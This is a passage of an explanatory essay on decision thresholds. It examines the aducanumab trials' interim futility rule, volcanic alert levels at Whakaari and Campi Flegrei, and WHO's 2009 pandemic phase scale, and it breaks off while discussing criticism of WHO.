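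### Two trials and one forecast

The two aducanumab trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) report the main results in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*. The 1,638 patients in EMERGE and 1,647 in ENGAGE received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of impairment. The planners hoped the drug would reduce the decline by about a quarter, or half a point.

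Once about half the patients had been enrolled long enough to finish, statisticians would calculate conditional power for each dose in each trial. The trials would count as futile if all four figures were below 20 percent. For the remaining patients, the statisticians would assume the average effect across both trials, as in the third row of the table above. Pooling makes sense if twin trials have similar results, because a larger sample gives a steadier estimate. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Superiority of combining two independent trials in interim futility analysis* that pooling improves decisions even when the effects differ by a small to moderate amount.

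In March 2017, while the trials were running, Biogen raised the high dose for patients with ApoE ε4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling more likely. About two-thirds of the patients carried the variant, and their high dose rose from 6 mg per kilogram of body weight to 10, the same as for noncarriers. ENGAGE had by then enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE, so fewer of its patients could benefit from the change. In EMERGE, 29 percent of the high-dose group received all 14 possible doses at 10 mg per kilogram, compared with 22 percent in ENGAGE. Biogen completed its statistical plan in September 2018, almost eighteen months after the change, but the futility rule was still based on the assumption that later patients would respond like earlier ones.

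The analysis used data up to 26 December 2018. High-dose patients in EMERGE had declined 18 percent less than those on placebo, while in ENGAGE they had declined 15 percent more. The two effects averaged to nearly zero. *Futility Analysis and Conditional Power*, a 2022 On Biostatistics blog post that swaps the names of the trials, lists the four conditional powers as 0, 11, 12 and 13 percent. The plan allowed the monitoring committee to consider other evidence, but it recommended stopping, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

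### The larger dataset

Doctors had continued to treat and assess patients until the announcement, and the final dataset contained 65 percent more observations than the one used for the forecast. In the table below, negative numbers mean less decline than on placebo.

| Trial and dose | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Relative difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, high | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | −22% | 0.012 |
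| EMERGE, low | −0.26 (−0.57 to 0.04) | −15% | 0.090 |
| ENGAGE, high | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) | +2% | 0.833 |
| ENGAGE, low | −0.18 (−0.47 to 0.11) | −12% | 0.225 |

In announcing the reversal, Biogen (2019) attributed the different outcome largely to patients' greater exposure to the high dose in the larger dataset. That cannot be the main reason the forecast failed, since the estimate for high-dose EMERGE had only moved from 18 to 22 percent. Pooling matters much more. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues recalculated conditional power from the December data using each trial's own trend and got 59 percent for high-dose EMERGE and 0 for high-dose ENGAGE, and with those figures the trials would have continued. In June 2019, FDA officials and the company agreed that it would have been better not to declare futility.

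The dosing amendment may still help explain why the trials differed. FDA reviewers found that the ENGAGE patients with the most exposure to the full dose did about as well as similar patients in EMERGE. They also found that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to have more people whose disease progressed unusually fast. But patients who can tolerate many full doses may differ from those who can't, so comparing patients by exposure loses the protection of randomization. ENGAGE's low-dose group did better than its high-dose group, which the dosing explanation doesn't easily account for.

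Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, suspected that EMERGE looked positive because its placebo patients did worse after the amendment. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, replied that the drug's advantage was 0.35 points among patients from before the amendment and 0.38 among those from after it. The similarity answers Massie's objection, but it also provides little evidence that the higher dose made a difference. Because the trial stopped early, many of the later patients never had a final assessment, which further weakens the comparison.

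### From the advisory vote to withdrawal

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, "viewed independently and without regard for" ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain (Biogen, *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease*, 2020). *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that the committee also objected to how the agency had framed the questions, and that some members could not tell the FDA's views from Biogen's in the joint briefing document. The biostatistician Scott Emerson, who sat on the committee, gives the overall vote on approval as none for, ten against and one abstention in his lecture slides, *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022).

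The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which requires strong evidence of an effect on a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and a further trial to confirm that benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's, in both trials, but in ENGAGE the high dose did so without slowing patients' decline. In its memo, the FDA acknowledged this exception and argued that in every other group, and across similar antibodies, removing more plaque was associated with less decline.

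Several committee members resigned, and in 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial. Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024) reports that the company cited likely advances in the field and the time and money the trial would take, and denied any concern about safety or efficacy.

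### A bad rule or a bad reversal

Emerson blames the futility rule, even though he opposed the drug's approval. He thinks Biogen should have dropped the futility analysis once it raised the dose. He considers 20 percent far too high a cutoff at the halfway point. His preferred design would stop there only if conditional power was below 1.5 percent in both trials. He would also have looked at the data that had arrived since December, which he estimates added 15 to 20 percent more information, before acting on the committee's advice.

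Emerson also found two versions of the threshold. Biogen and the FDA describe the trials as futile if every comparison had less than a 20 percent chance of success. In the other version, they were futile if there was less than a 20 percent chance that *both* trials would succeed. ENGAGE had almost no chance of success by December 2018, so the trials would have been futile under the second version even without pooling. The FDA usually expects two convincing trials before it approves a drug. If Biogen wanted to know whether it would get two, the futility finding was correct. NeurologyLive reports that Emerson and two colleagues (Alexander et al.) also concluded that the original finding was right.

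Biogen's critics also object to how it used the results afterward. Picking the better of two trials, like looking repeatedly at one, makes a false positive more likely. If the drug had no effect, the chance of a difference as large as EMERGE's would be 1.2 percent in a single trial but about 2.4 percent in the better of two. Emerson notes that the FDA has historically wanted a p-value below 0.01 when it relies on one trial, and EMERGE would have missed that standard even if ENGAGE had never taken place. Krudys, however, found EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" because high-dose patients also did better on all three secondary measures. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* faults the FDA's statistical review for errors and its clinical review for setting ENGAGE aside too easily. It concludes that the difference between the trials was real and that their only flaw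 was stopping early.

Stopping early saved very little. Recruitment had ended in July 2018, so the last patients would have finished treatment around January 2020, about ten months after Biogen stopped the trials. Only 55 percent of patients completed the study, and Emerson estimates that the final data held about three-quarters of the planned information. The missing data would probably not have given ENGAGE a positive result, but most of it would have come from patients who joined after the amendment, so it would have tested the dosing explanation properly. According to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease*, the false alarm also ended EVOLVE, a separate trial on managing the drug's side effects.

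When Biogen changed its mind, it could not undo the effects of stopping the trials, because patients had already stopped taking the drug. An organization whose response is irreversible should check that its tripwire was right before acting on it, especially when waiting a few more weeks would do little harm. It is also better placed to check before the decision than after it. By October 2019 Biogen had a large commercial interest in finding that its own rule had been wrong, which made even its sound criticisms of the rule harder to trust.

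### Testing a rule before adopting it

Statisticians can find many of these problems in advance by testing the rule on simulated trials. They choose a drug's true effect, generate thousands of trials, and count how often the rule stops them. They can also use data from completed trials. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* (Sully, Julious and Nicholl, 2014) added a futility analysis at various points to each of 33 completed British trials.

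The table below applies the idea to a simplified version of Biogen's rule, with one dose instead of two. Each trial is exactly half finished and has 90 percent power to detect the effect the planners hope for. The percentages, calculated from the formula above, show how often the sponsor would stop both trials.

| What the drug really does | Using each trial's own trend | Using the pooled trend |
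|---|---|---|
| Nothing in either trial | 69% | 82% |
| Works as hoped in both | 1% | 1% |
| Works as hoped in one, does nothing in the other | 8% | 16% |
| Works half as well as hoped in the first half of both trials, and fully in the second | 18% | 27% |

Pooling looks excellent if the trials agree, because it stops more useless drugs and hardly ever stops a good one. If the drug works in only one trial, however, pooling doubles the risk of a false alarm. The last row simulates a dose increase partway through. Each of those trials would have a 68 percent chance of success if completed, yet the pooled rule would stop both more than a quarter of the time.

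A sponsor with this table could still choose to pool, since ending trials of useless drugs has value. It could also add a condition, such as pooling only when the interim results are similar. The calculation requires no patient data, so Biogen could have done it before the first patient enrolled and repeated it when the company raised the dose in 2017.

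## Whakaari and Campi Flegrei: volcanic alert levels under slow unrest

Volcano observatories publish alert levels that describe a volcano's state, and officials, airlines and tour operators use them to decide what to do. Most alert levels rest on scientists' judgment rather than a numerical threshold like a clinical trial's stopping boundary, and many do not commit anyone to a response. At Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, scientists raised the level on 18 November 2019, but tours continued, and an eruption three weeks later killed 22 people. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic field on the western edge of Naples, the level has been yellow since 2012, although the ground has risen by more than a meter and the earthquakes have become much stronger.

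### How an observatory sets the level

The main signals of unrest are earthquakes, ground movement and gas. Rising magma cracks the rock around it, lifts and tilts the surface, and gives off carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide. Seismometers, GPS stations and gas sensors can detect these changes, but the changes don't always mean an eruption is coming. Hot water under pressure also lifts the ground, and magma often stops before it reaches the surface.

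In New Zealand, a team at the research institute GNS Science (now part of Earth Sciences New Zealand) met weekly to review the data and set an alert level from 0 to 5. Level 1 means minor unrest and level 2 means moderate to heightened unrest. Levels 3, 4 and 5 are for eruptions of increasing size, so a volcano stays at 2 or below until it erupts. A rise from 1 to 2 implies an eruption has become more likely, but the scale gives no probability.

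Other countries use different scales, and in some of them level 1 is the most dangerous. Some scales include a recommended action, such as closing an area around the crater, or an estimate of the time left before an eruption. The World Organization of Volcano Observatories explains in *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* that there is no international standard except for aviation, because volcanoes and monitoring networks vary widely and populations have different needs and languages.

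Fixed numerical criteria run into similar problems within a single country. A hundred small earthquakes in a week may be normal at a volcano that erupts every few months and alarming at one that has been quiet for centuries. The count also depends on how many seismometers are nearby. A trial statistician can calculate how often chance alone would cross a boundary because patients are assigned to treatments at random. Volcanologists have no equivalent to random assignment, and at many volcanoes instruments have recorded few eruptions or none. The Philippines, which developed a five-step scale during the Pinatubo crisis of 1991, therefore has separate criteria for each volcano.

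Without fixed numerical thresholds, scientists can consider how a change of alert level will affect the people who hear about it. *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (Fearnley, 2013) draws on interviews from 2007 to 2009 at the US Geological Survey's observatories in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley and Yellowstone. Scientists there often found the data hard to interpret. When they chose a level, they also consulted locally and weighed the social and political consequences.

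Indonesian scientists did something similar in 2013, when the volcano Sinabung was sending ash 7 to 10 km into the air. They kept the alert below the highest level because few people on the ground were in danger, and waited to raise it until a lava dome at the summit seemed likely to collapse. This made sense for timing an evacuation, but it would have misled anyone who read the alert level as a plain description of the volcano.

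### How often the level rises in time

Volcanologists have compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They looked at the 30 days before each eruption and at what happened to the level afterward.

| What the observatory did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised the level | 75 | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
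| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Observatories had raised the alert level before only 38 of the 194 eruptions, or about a fifth. They raised it in time for 29 percent of eruptions at volcanoes with closed vents, compared with 15 percent at those with open vents. Magma has to break rock to get out of a closed vent, which gives more warning. Equipment also mattered. Observatories raised the level in time for 14 percent of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and 43 percent at those with three or four plus other instruments.

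Observatories also raised the level about 59 times without an eruption following. Excluding alerts that came too late, they gave roughly 102 early warnings, and in 38 cases, a little over a third, the volcano erupted while the level was still raised. That is a high success rate for a warning that usually does much less harm than the disaster it might prevent. Observatories that raised the level at, say, a 10 percent chance of eruption would probably have more false alarms and fewer missed eruptions. The volcanologists who compiled the figures also recommend raising levels more readily while the science is still uncertain.

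They could not have caught every eruption that way, because many in the sample were small steam explosions, which may give no detectable warning. The sample also excludes Italy, and nobody knows how many episodes of unrest passed without either an alert or an eruption.

### Whakaari at level 2

Whakaari, also called White Island, lies 48 km off New Zealand's North Island. By 2019, tourists had been walking across its crater floor to a hot lake for about thirty years. The island is prone to steam explosions, which can send a cloud of hot gas and rock across the ground faster than anyone can run. GNS assumed such a cloud would kill 95 percent of the people it caught.

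On 27 April 2016, with the alert level at 1, an explosion on Whakaari sent a cloud over 95 percent of the tourist trail. It was ten at night and the island was empty. Government agencies met two days later and assured the responsible minister that "robust arrangements" existed for significant volcanic activity. A workplace-safety official noted that GNS had stopped sending its own staff to the island, but thought this did not necessarily make it unsafe for tourists.

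The High Court judgment in the later prosecution, *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (Moore, 2025), gives a detailed account of the events of 2019.

| Date in 2019 | Level | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 1 | GNS reports a swarm of earthquakes, and the largest tour company cancels that day's tours |
| 27 June | 2 | GNS raises the level and lowers it again four days later |
| 30 October | 1 | GNS reports increased activity but is uncertain what it means |
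| 18 November | 2 | GNS raises the level, with signals "just above" the range for minor unrest |
| 3 December | 2 | The vent is throwing mud 20 to 30 meters into the air, and GNS sees no direct hazard to visitors |
| 8 December | 2 | Seismic energy rises sharply in the evening |
| 9 December | 2 | The volcano erupts at 2:11 pm |

The evidence in November was borderline. GNS wrote that the island might be entering a period when eruptions were "more likely than normal," but that an increase in gas could also explain the recent observations. On the day GNS raised the alert level, one of its volcanologists told Radio New Zealand that tour groups could still visit. A volcanologist also told the duty officer at the national emergency agency that the increase was "very small" and that visitors faced "no higher risk." The officer concluded that no action was needed.

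GNS was more cautious with its own employees, who needed special approval to enter a zone around the crater lake. Between 30 September and early December, GNS expanded that zone from 220 to 520 meters. Throughout this period, tourists were walking to the lake's edge, well inside the zone. The effective threshold for staff was far lower than the one for visitors, even though the readings were the same.

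The regional emergency group's plan, updated in September 2019, listed tasks for each alert level, including level 2, and the group kept the tour operators informed. But the plan did not specify a level at which the island would close. It said only that there "may be a point in time" when the risk became too great for people to land. The group's controller would decide when that point had been reached after consulting GNS, the police and the tour operators, and considering what a closure would cost the operators.

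Even then, the preferred option was an agreement with the tour companies. If that failed, the group could approach the island's owners, put up warning signs or, as a last resort, declare an emergency that would lapse after seven days unless renewed. Of the parts of a tripwire, Whakaari had an indicator and a body to read it, but no threshold for the response that would have saved lives.

A threshold based only on one day's danger might still have missed much of the risk. Suppose the chance of an explosion that sweeps the path is 1 in 2,000 on any given day. A visitor who spends an hour on the island then has about a 1 in 48,000 chance of being caught, which many people would accept. But if the companies have groups on the island for six hours a day all year, the chance that an explosion catches one of them is about 4.6 percent a year, or 37 percent over a decade. Assessing each tour separately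 would miss this total risk. The regional group was supposed to consider it, and the 2016 explosion had shown that it was real.

Seven tours had already visited and left Whakaari on 9 December when it erupted with 47 people on the island. All 25 survivors were seriously injured.

### The prosecutions

WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace-safety regulator, prosecuted 13 defendants. Judges dismissed the charges against six, including the national emergency agency and the three brothers whose family owned the island. Six others pleaded guilty, including GNS and all the companies that ran walking tours. GNS admitted only to failing in its duty to its own workers. A judge dismissed its other charge, which concerned the safety of everyone else.

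That left Whakaari Management, the family company that licensed the tours and earned almost NZ$1 million a year from them. The District Court convicted it in October 2023 and later fined it NZ$1,045,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$4,880,000 in reparations. Moore quashed the conviction on 27 February 2025. He ruled that the company did not need its own risk assessment because it could reasonably rely on the government agencies, which had reviewed the arrangements in 2016 and found no need to change them. The largest tour company had also passed two safety audits.

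Those audits were poor. An independent review after the eruption found that neither auditor had used an expert on volcanoes. WorkSafe had accepted this for the second audit because the tour company already had GNS as its technical adviser. The emergency agency also relied on GNS, and the island's owners relied on the agencies and the audits. Each of these parties could name someone better placed to judge the danger, but GNS had no power to close the island.

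Moore did not accept the company's argument that a proper assessment would have made no difference because GNS would only have repeated its advice of "no higher risk." He thought it more likely that the company would have learned about the staff maps, and that this would have influenced any decision about the tours. He wrote that the 47 people "should never have been there" and cited "multiple systemic failures." In *WorkSafe's Statement on High Court decision*, the regulator said that it was considering an appeal and that the other six convictions stood.

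The case has also made the volcano harder to monitor. After the charges, Whakaari Management withdrew GNS's permission to land, so the institute could no longer maintain its instruments there. When the island began erupting ash continuously in October 2026, scientists confirmed this from an aircraft and raised the alert level from 2 to 3 (News Wire, *White Island erupting ash as New Zealand volcano alert rises to 3*, 2026). They lowered it about two weeks later, when the eruption ended (SunLive, *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends*, 2026).

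### Campi Flegrei: fourteen years at yellow

Campi Flegrei last erupted in 1538. About half a million people now live in the zone that Italy would evacuate before another eruption. The national Civil Protection Department sets the alert level after consulting a commission of experts, and its plan assigns duties to each color-coded level.

| Color | What the authorities must do |
|---|---|
| Green | Monitor as usual |
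| Yellow | Monitor more closely and check the emergency plans |
| Orange | Empty the hospitals and prisons in the danger zone, and help residents who choose to leave |
| Red | Evacuate the whole zone within 72 hours |

These duties are much clearer than those at Whakaari, but the step from yellow to orange is very large. Residents have to do almost nothing at yellow, while at orange the state would move thousands of patients and prisoners and tell half a million people that it thinks an eruption may be near.

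The department raised the level from green to yellow in December 2012. The ground at Pozzuoli, the town at the center of the field, had begun rising in 2005, and by the middle of 2025 it had risen about 1.4 meters. The rate of uplift peaked at about 15 mm a month in 2023, 20 mm in 2024 and 30 mm in early 2025, then slowed again. The magnitude of the year's strongest earthquake rose from 3.6 in 2022 to 4.2 in 2023, 4.4 in 2024 and 4.6 in 2025. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake in the summer of 2026 released about 45 times as much energy as the strongest one of 2022.

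The debate over raising the alert level to orange became serious in the autumn of 2023, after the magnitude 4.2 earthquake. The expert commission saw stronger evidence that magma was contributing to the uplift. Nello Musumeci, the minister for civil protection, raised the possibility of moving to orange, but the level stayed at yellow.

Earlier unrest at Campi Flegrei supports that decision. Between 1982 and 1984 the ground at Pozzuoli rose about 1.8 meters, much faster than in recent years, and some 40,000 people left the town. There was no eruption, and the ground then sank for two decades. An episode from 1969 to 1972 also ended without an eruption.

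Others read the same history as a warning. Christopher Kilburn and colleagues argued in 2023 that each episode has stretched and weakened the crust, leaving it closer to breaking when the next one starts. If they are right, the quiet endings of 1972 and 1984 are less reassuring than they look. Limoncelli (2026), in *Campi Flegrei, esperto avverte*, reports a similar view from Giuseppe De Natale, a former director of the Vesuvius Observatory, which monitors the area. Speaking for himself after the magnitude 4.7 earthquake, De Natale said that pressure under the volcano had been growing since 1950, increasing the risk of an eruption.

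More data may not settle this disagreement soon, because both sides expect the ground to keep rising for now. The scale also doesn't specify how much uplift warrants orange. Each month's reading differs only slightly from the last, so there is rarely a good reason to change the color in any given month. Orange is also hard to sustain. A hospital can close for a few weeks, but the present unrest has lasted two decades, and a government that moved to orange could have to stay there for years.

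The alert color is meant to track the chance of an eruption, but much of the harm so far has come from earthquakes, and gas is a growing concern. In November 2026 the Vesuvius Observatory warned about toxic gas at the Solfatara, a crater in Pozzuoli with homes nearby, and advised that the farther away people moved, the better (Ottopagine's *Campi Flegrei, l'allarme dell'INGV* (2026)). The government is offering residents money to leave, but local committees have called its latest decree insufficient (Cronaca Flegrea's *Decreto Campi Flegrei, i cittadini non ci stanno «Provvedimento insufficiente»* (2026)).

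None of this required a change in the alert color. In August, Zazoom's *Allerta vulcanica ai Campi Flegrei cosa significano i livelli e le fasi* (2026) described the volcano as in "medium disequilibrium," short of a full emergency. On 7 December the observatory's director, Lucia Pappalardo, denied any disagreement with Musumeci and said there was no emergency. In Cronaca Flegrea's *Evacuazione Solfatara, l’INGV precisa* (2026), she describes the payments as a long-term way to reduce risk. Italy has in effect added a response between yellow and orange without changing the scale. That is probably sensible, since paying people to move suits a danger that may last for decades. But it means residents can no longer tell from the color alone what the authorities think they should do.

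### Guadeloupe, 1976

The best-known argument for caution about evacuations comes from the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, where the volcano La Soufrière began producing steam explosions in July 1976. Officials had reason to be afraid, because a 1902 eruption on neighboring Martinique had killed about 28,000 people in a town that the authorities had not evacuated. On 15 August the prefect ordered more than 70,000 people to leave.

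The scientists disagreed in public. Haroun Tazieff, a famous volcanologist, insisted that the explosions involved only steam and that the evacuation was unnecessary. Claude Allègre, who headed the institute where Tazieff worked, supported the evacuation. One team reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that new magma was near the surface, but later analysis did not confirm the finding. In November an international panel judged a magmatic eruption unlikely, and people began to go home. The steam explosions continued into 1977, and no magma reached the surface.

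More than 70,000 people spent over three months away from their homes, which interrupted their work, schooling and family life. Basse-Terre, the island's capital, lost business that never came back. People in France remembered the quarrel as much as the volcano, and the episode damaged the reputation of volcanology there.

The evacuation may still have been the right decision. In 2014 Thea Hincks and colleagues combined the 1976 observations in a statistical model and concluded that a formal analysis at the time would have supported the authorities' concern and the decision to evacuate. But officials had not said beforehand what probability of eruption would justify moving people, so they could not show afterward that the decision was sound despite the false alarm.

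### Probabilities and action levels

Warner Marzocchi and Gordon Woo proposed a remedy in papers published in 2007 and 2009. Scientists would estimate the probability of an eruption, and the authorities would use the cost-loss rule to agree in advance on the probability at which they would evacuate.

To estimate the probability, volcanologists often use an event tree, which breaks an eruption into steps. For the first three steps,

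P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma is the cause, given unrest) × P(eruption, given magmatic unrest).

Suppose the volcano is clearly restless, so the first term is 1. If scientists estimate a 60 percent chance that magma is responsible, and a 5 percent chance that magmatic unrest will lead to an eruption within a month, the probability of an eruption that month is 3 percent. If new gas measurements raise those estimates to 90 and 20 percent, the probability rises to 18 percent. Further branches can cover the size of the eruption and the location of the vent, which matters at Campi Flegrei because the next vent could open almost anywhere in a densely populated area.

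The action level depends on what an evacuation costs and how many lives it would save. Suppose that moving one person costs €20,000, that the government values preventing a death at €3 million, and that an eruption would kill one in ten of those who stayed. The expected loss from an eruption is then €300,000 per person who stays, so the government should evacuate when the probability of an eruption passes about 7 percent. If the eruption would kill half of them, the level falls to 1.3 percent. Other reasonable values nearly always give a level far below 50 percent. Most evacuations will therefore turn out to have been unnecessary, and a government can explain this much more easily before the first one than after it.

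The period covered by the probability matters as much as the number. If the action level is 7 percent a month, a volcano with a steady 1 percent chance of erupting each month never triggers an evacuation, even though it has a 70 percent chance of erupting within ten years. Lowering the monthly level to 1 percent would not help much, since people cannot stay away for a decade. A slow danger like this needs a second threshold, based on the long-term probability and tied to a response that people can sustain for years, such as stricter building rules or help with moving.

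Supporters of expert judgment reply that the probabilities are less objective than they look. Campi Flegrei has erupted once in recorded history, so many of the figures in its event tree come from expert opinion. A group of experienced scientists can also notice something the tree has no branch for. Both points are fair, but an expert who recommends staying at yellow also relies on some belief about how likely an eruption is, and the event tree at least makes that belief explicit.

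Papale illustrates this with a chart from an exercise at Campi Flegrei. One group of scientists invented a volcanic crisis and released the data gradually to another group, who interpreted them without knowing how the crisis would end. The chart tracks the daily probabilities of magmatic unrest and of an eruption over the last five months of the crisis. Officials could have compared such a curve with an action level every day.

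### Separating the forecast from the decision

In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (2017), Paolo Papale objects mainly to alert levels themselves, arguing that they imply an ability to predict eruptions that volcanologists don't have, and that they turn scientists into decision-makers. If an orange alert triggers hospital evacuations, the volcanologists who choose orange have decided to evacuate the hospitals, though they have no special knowledge of hospitals and no mandate from voters. Papale wants scientists to give probabilities, with their uncertainties, and elected or appointed officials to make the decisions. The two groups would talk constantly so that each understood the other's terms.

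Scientists also have a personal interest in this separation. Bretton et al. (2018) discuss the manslaughter trial of six scientists and a government official after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. The prosecution centered on reassurances given to residents before the earthquake. A court convicted all seven, and an appeals court later cleared the scientists.

Whakaari supports part of Papale's case. When a volcanologist said on the radio that tours could still visit, he was answering a question about acceptable risk, which GNS had no authority to settle. Giving the probability that an explosion would reach the path that week would have been more useful and harder to mistake for permission. But separating the scientists' role from the officials' would not have been enough, because officials already had the power to seek a closure and took the scientists' reassurance as a reason to do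 nothing. If scientists stop advising on what to do, someone else has to accept that job and decide beforehand the probability at which they will act.

Forecasts are also hard to separate from decisions in practice. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether they would evacuate a hypothetical town based on an eruption forecast. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast gave the probability in words instead of numbers. A scientist who writes "likely" instead of "70 percent" can therefore influence the decision, even without intending to.

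An agreed action level can tempt experts to shade their estimates. If they know that an answer of 7 percent will force half a million people from their homes, some may find reasons to say 5, and others who are frightened may say 10. Jacopo Selva and colleagues, who built the event tree for Campi Flegrei, reduced this problem by asking experts in advance which measurements would count as signs of magma and how much weight each should have. In a crisis, the scientists would enter the readings and the model would calculate the probability. They could still argue that the model was wrong, but they would have to do so openly, against weights they had chosen before the crisis.

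## The World Health Organization's pandemic phases and emergency declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used two kinds of alarm for epidemics. The first was a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, with written criteria for each phase. The second, still in use, is the public health emergency of international concern, a yes-or-no declaration by WHO's Director-General. Unlike most volcanic alert levels, the phase scale had an explicit threshold, and a new flu virus had plainly passed it when WHO declared a pandemic in June 2009. Governments had still urged WHO to hold off, and critics later accused it of changing the definition of a pandemic to suit drug companies. Both disputes arose because the scale measured how far a virus had spread, while people also wanted to know how dangerous it was.

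### The six phases

WHO published its first pandemic plan in 1999, two years after the bird flu virus H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong. It revised the plan in 2005 and April 2009. The table summarizes the 2009 scale as it appears in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine.

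| Phase | What has happened | What countries should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A flu virus is circulating in animals, and by phase 3 it has infected scattered people or small clusters | Write and rehearse plans |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to keep an outbreak going in a community | Try to contain it at the source |
| 5 | Two countries in one WHO region have sustained community outbreaks | Carry out the national pandemic plan if affected, and get ready if not |
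| 6 | A country in a second region has one too | The same as in phase 5 |

The criteria for phase 6 did not include severity, so it could be declared even if no one had died. One reason for the omission was timing. Officials can often see within weeks where a virus is spreading, but its death rate takes longer to estimate because the first patients tested are usually the sickest. Another reason was that most of the planning had been for H5N1, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, and planners who expected a similar virus had little need to ask whether a pandemic would be serious.

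*The WHO Pandemic Phases*, an extract from the guidance, says that WHO meant the phases to guide countries' actions, not to predict the course of an epidemic. Yet an affected country had the same instructions in phase 6 as in phase 5. Phase 6 mattered mainly because of the word "pandemic" and the contracts that other people had tied to it.

### Six weeks at phase 5

On 23 April 2009, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that the same new H1N1 virus was making people ill in Mexico and California. Two days later WHO posted the revised scale on its website, and a committee of outside experts met to advise the Director-General, Margaret Chan. Chan declared an international emergency that day but kept the alert at phase 3.

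WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 on 29 April. Before the second move, Chan consulted only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, who agreed that the virus had already technically met the criterion. WHO moved to phase 6 six weeks later.

By 18 May, Japan had reported 129 cases, Spain 103 and the United Kingdom 102. It was debatable whether any of them had a "sustained community-level outbreak", since the guidance didn't specify how many cases that took or how long they had to continue. The answer also depended on whom a country tested, because testing mainly travelers and their contacts would find few cases among anyone else.

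At WHO's annual assembly in Geneva that week, Britain, Japan, China and several other countries urged WHO to consider the disease's severity before moving to phase 6. Most patients had recovered without treatment, and phase 6 could set off plans written for a much deadlier virus. WHO consulted its regions about severity, and the expert committee met on 5 June to discuss the results. WHO did not add a severity test, but its officials began explaining at every opportunity that a higher phase would not mean a more dangerous disease.

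By the second week of June, Australia had more than 1,000 cases. The committee met again on 11 June and unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Chan declared a pandemic that evening. According to WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1): pandemic alert phase 6 declared, of moderate severity* (2009), 74 countries had by then reported more than 27,000 cases and 141 deaths. WHO added the word "moderate", which was not part of the phase scale, because the phase number alone would have misled people. The next day, its regional director for the Western Pacific insisted that phase 6 was "not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous" (WHO 2009).

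WHO kept its written threshold for declaring a pandemic but applied a higher one in practice. Fineberg's committee concluded that WHO delayed the declaration until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

A small edit to WHO's website also caused more trouble than the delay. For years, one page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness." In early May, after a CNN reporter asked how that fitted the new virus, WHO removed the phrase without announcing the change. The criteria for phase 6 had not required severe illness in the 2005 plan either, so the edit made the page consistent with the scale. But anyone who compared the old and new pages could reasonably think that WHO was lowering its threshold for a pandemic just before it declared one.

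### Contracts that depended on phase 6

Before 2009, some governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that would take effect when WHO declared phase 6. Germany had one with GlaxoSmithKline. For these governments, WHO's declaration worked as an automatic tripwire, although WHO had not promised any vaccine orders and could not adjust their size.

Other governments placed orders without such a trigger. The first vaccines arrived about five months after manufacturers began work. By then public concern had faded in some countries, and tests had shown that most people needed one dose instead of two. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated roughly six million people. Many poorer countries had little or no vaccine during the pandemic, though WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries.

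Basing these contracts on spread made sense because vaccine takes months to make, and a government that waits to learn how deadly a virus is may receive its doses after the worst has passed. But the contracts could have reserved factory capacity at phase 6 and let governments reduce the order later. A firm order for the whole population committed governments to the most expensive response while they still knew little about the danger.

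### The accusations and the Fineberg review

By August 2010, when Chan declared the pandemic over, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. The true toll was much higher because many people died without being tested. A 2012 study estimated about 284,000 deaths in the first year, within the range of 250,000 to 500,000 deaths a year that WHO then gave for seasonal flu. But the victims were much younger than usual. In the United States, 87 percent of those who died were under 65.

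Many people concluded that WHO had exaggerated the threat. Politicians in the Council of Europe, a human-rights body, accused it of wasting public money, and the medical journal *BMJ* reported that drug companies had paid experts who helped write WHO's earlier flu guidance. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) records the accusation that WHO had removed severity from its guidelines in April 2009, which WHO denied.

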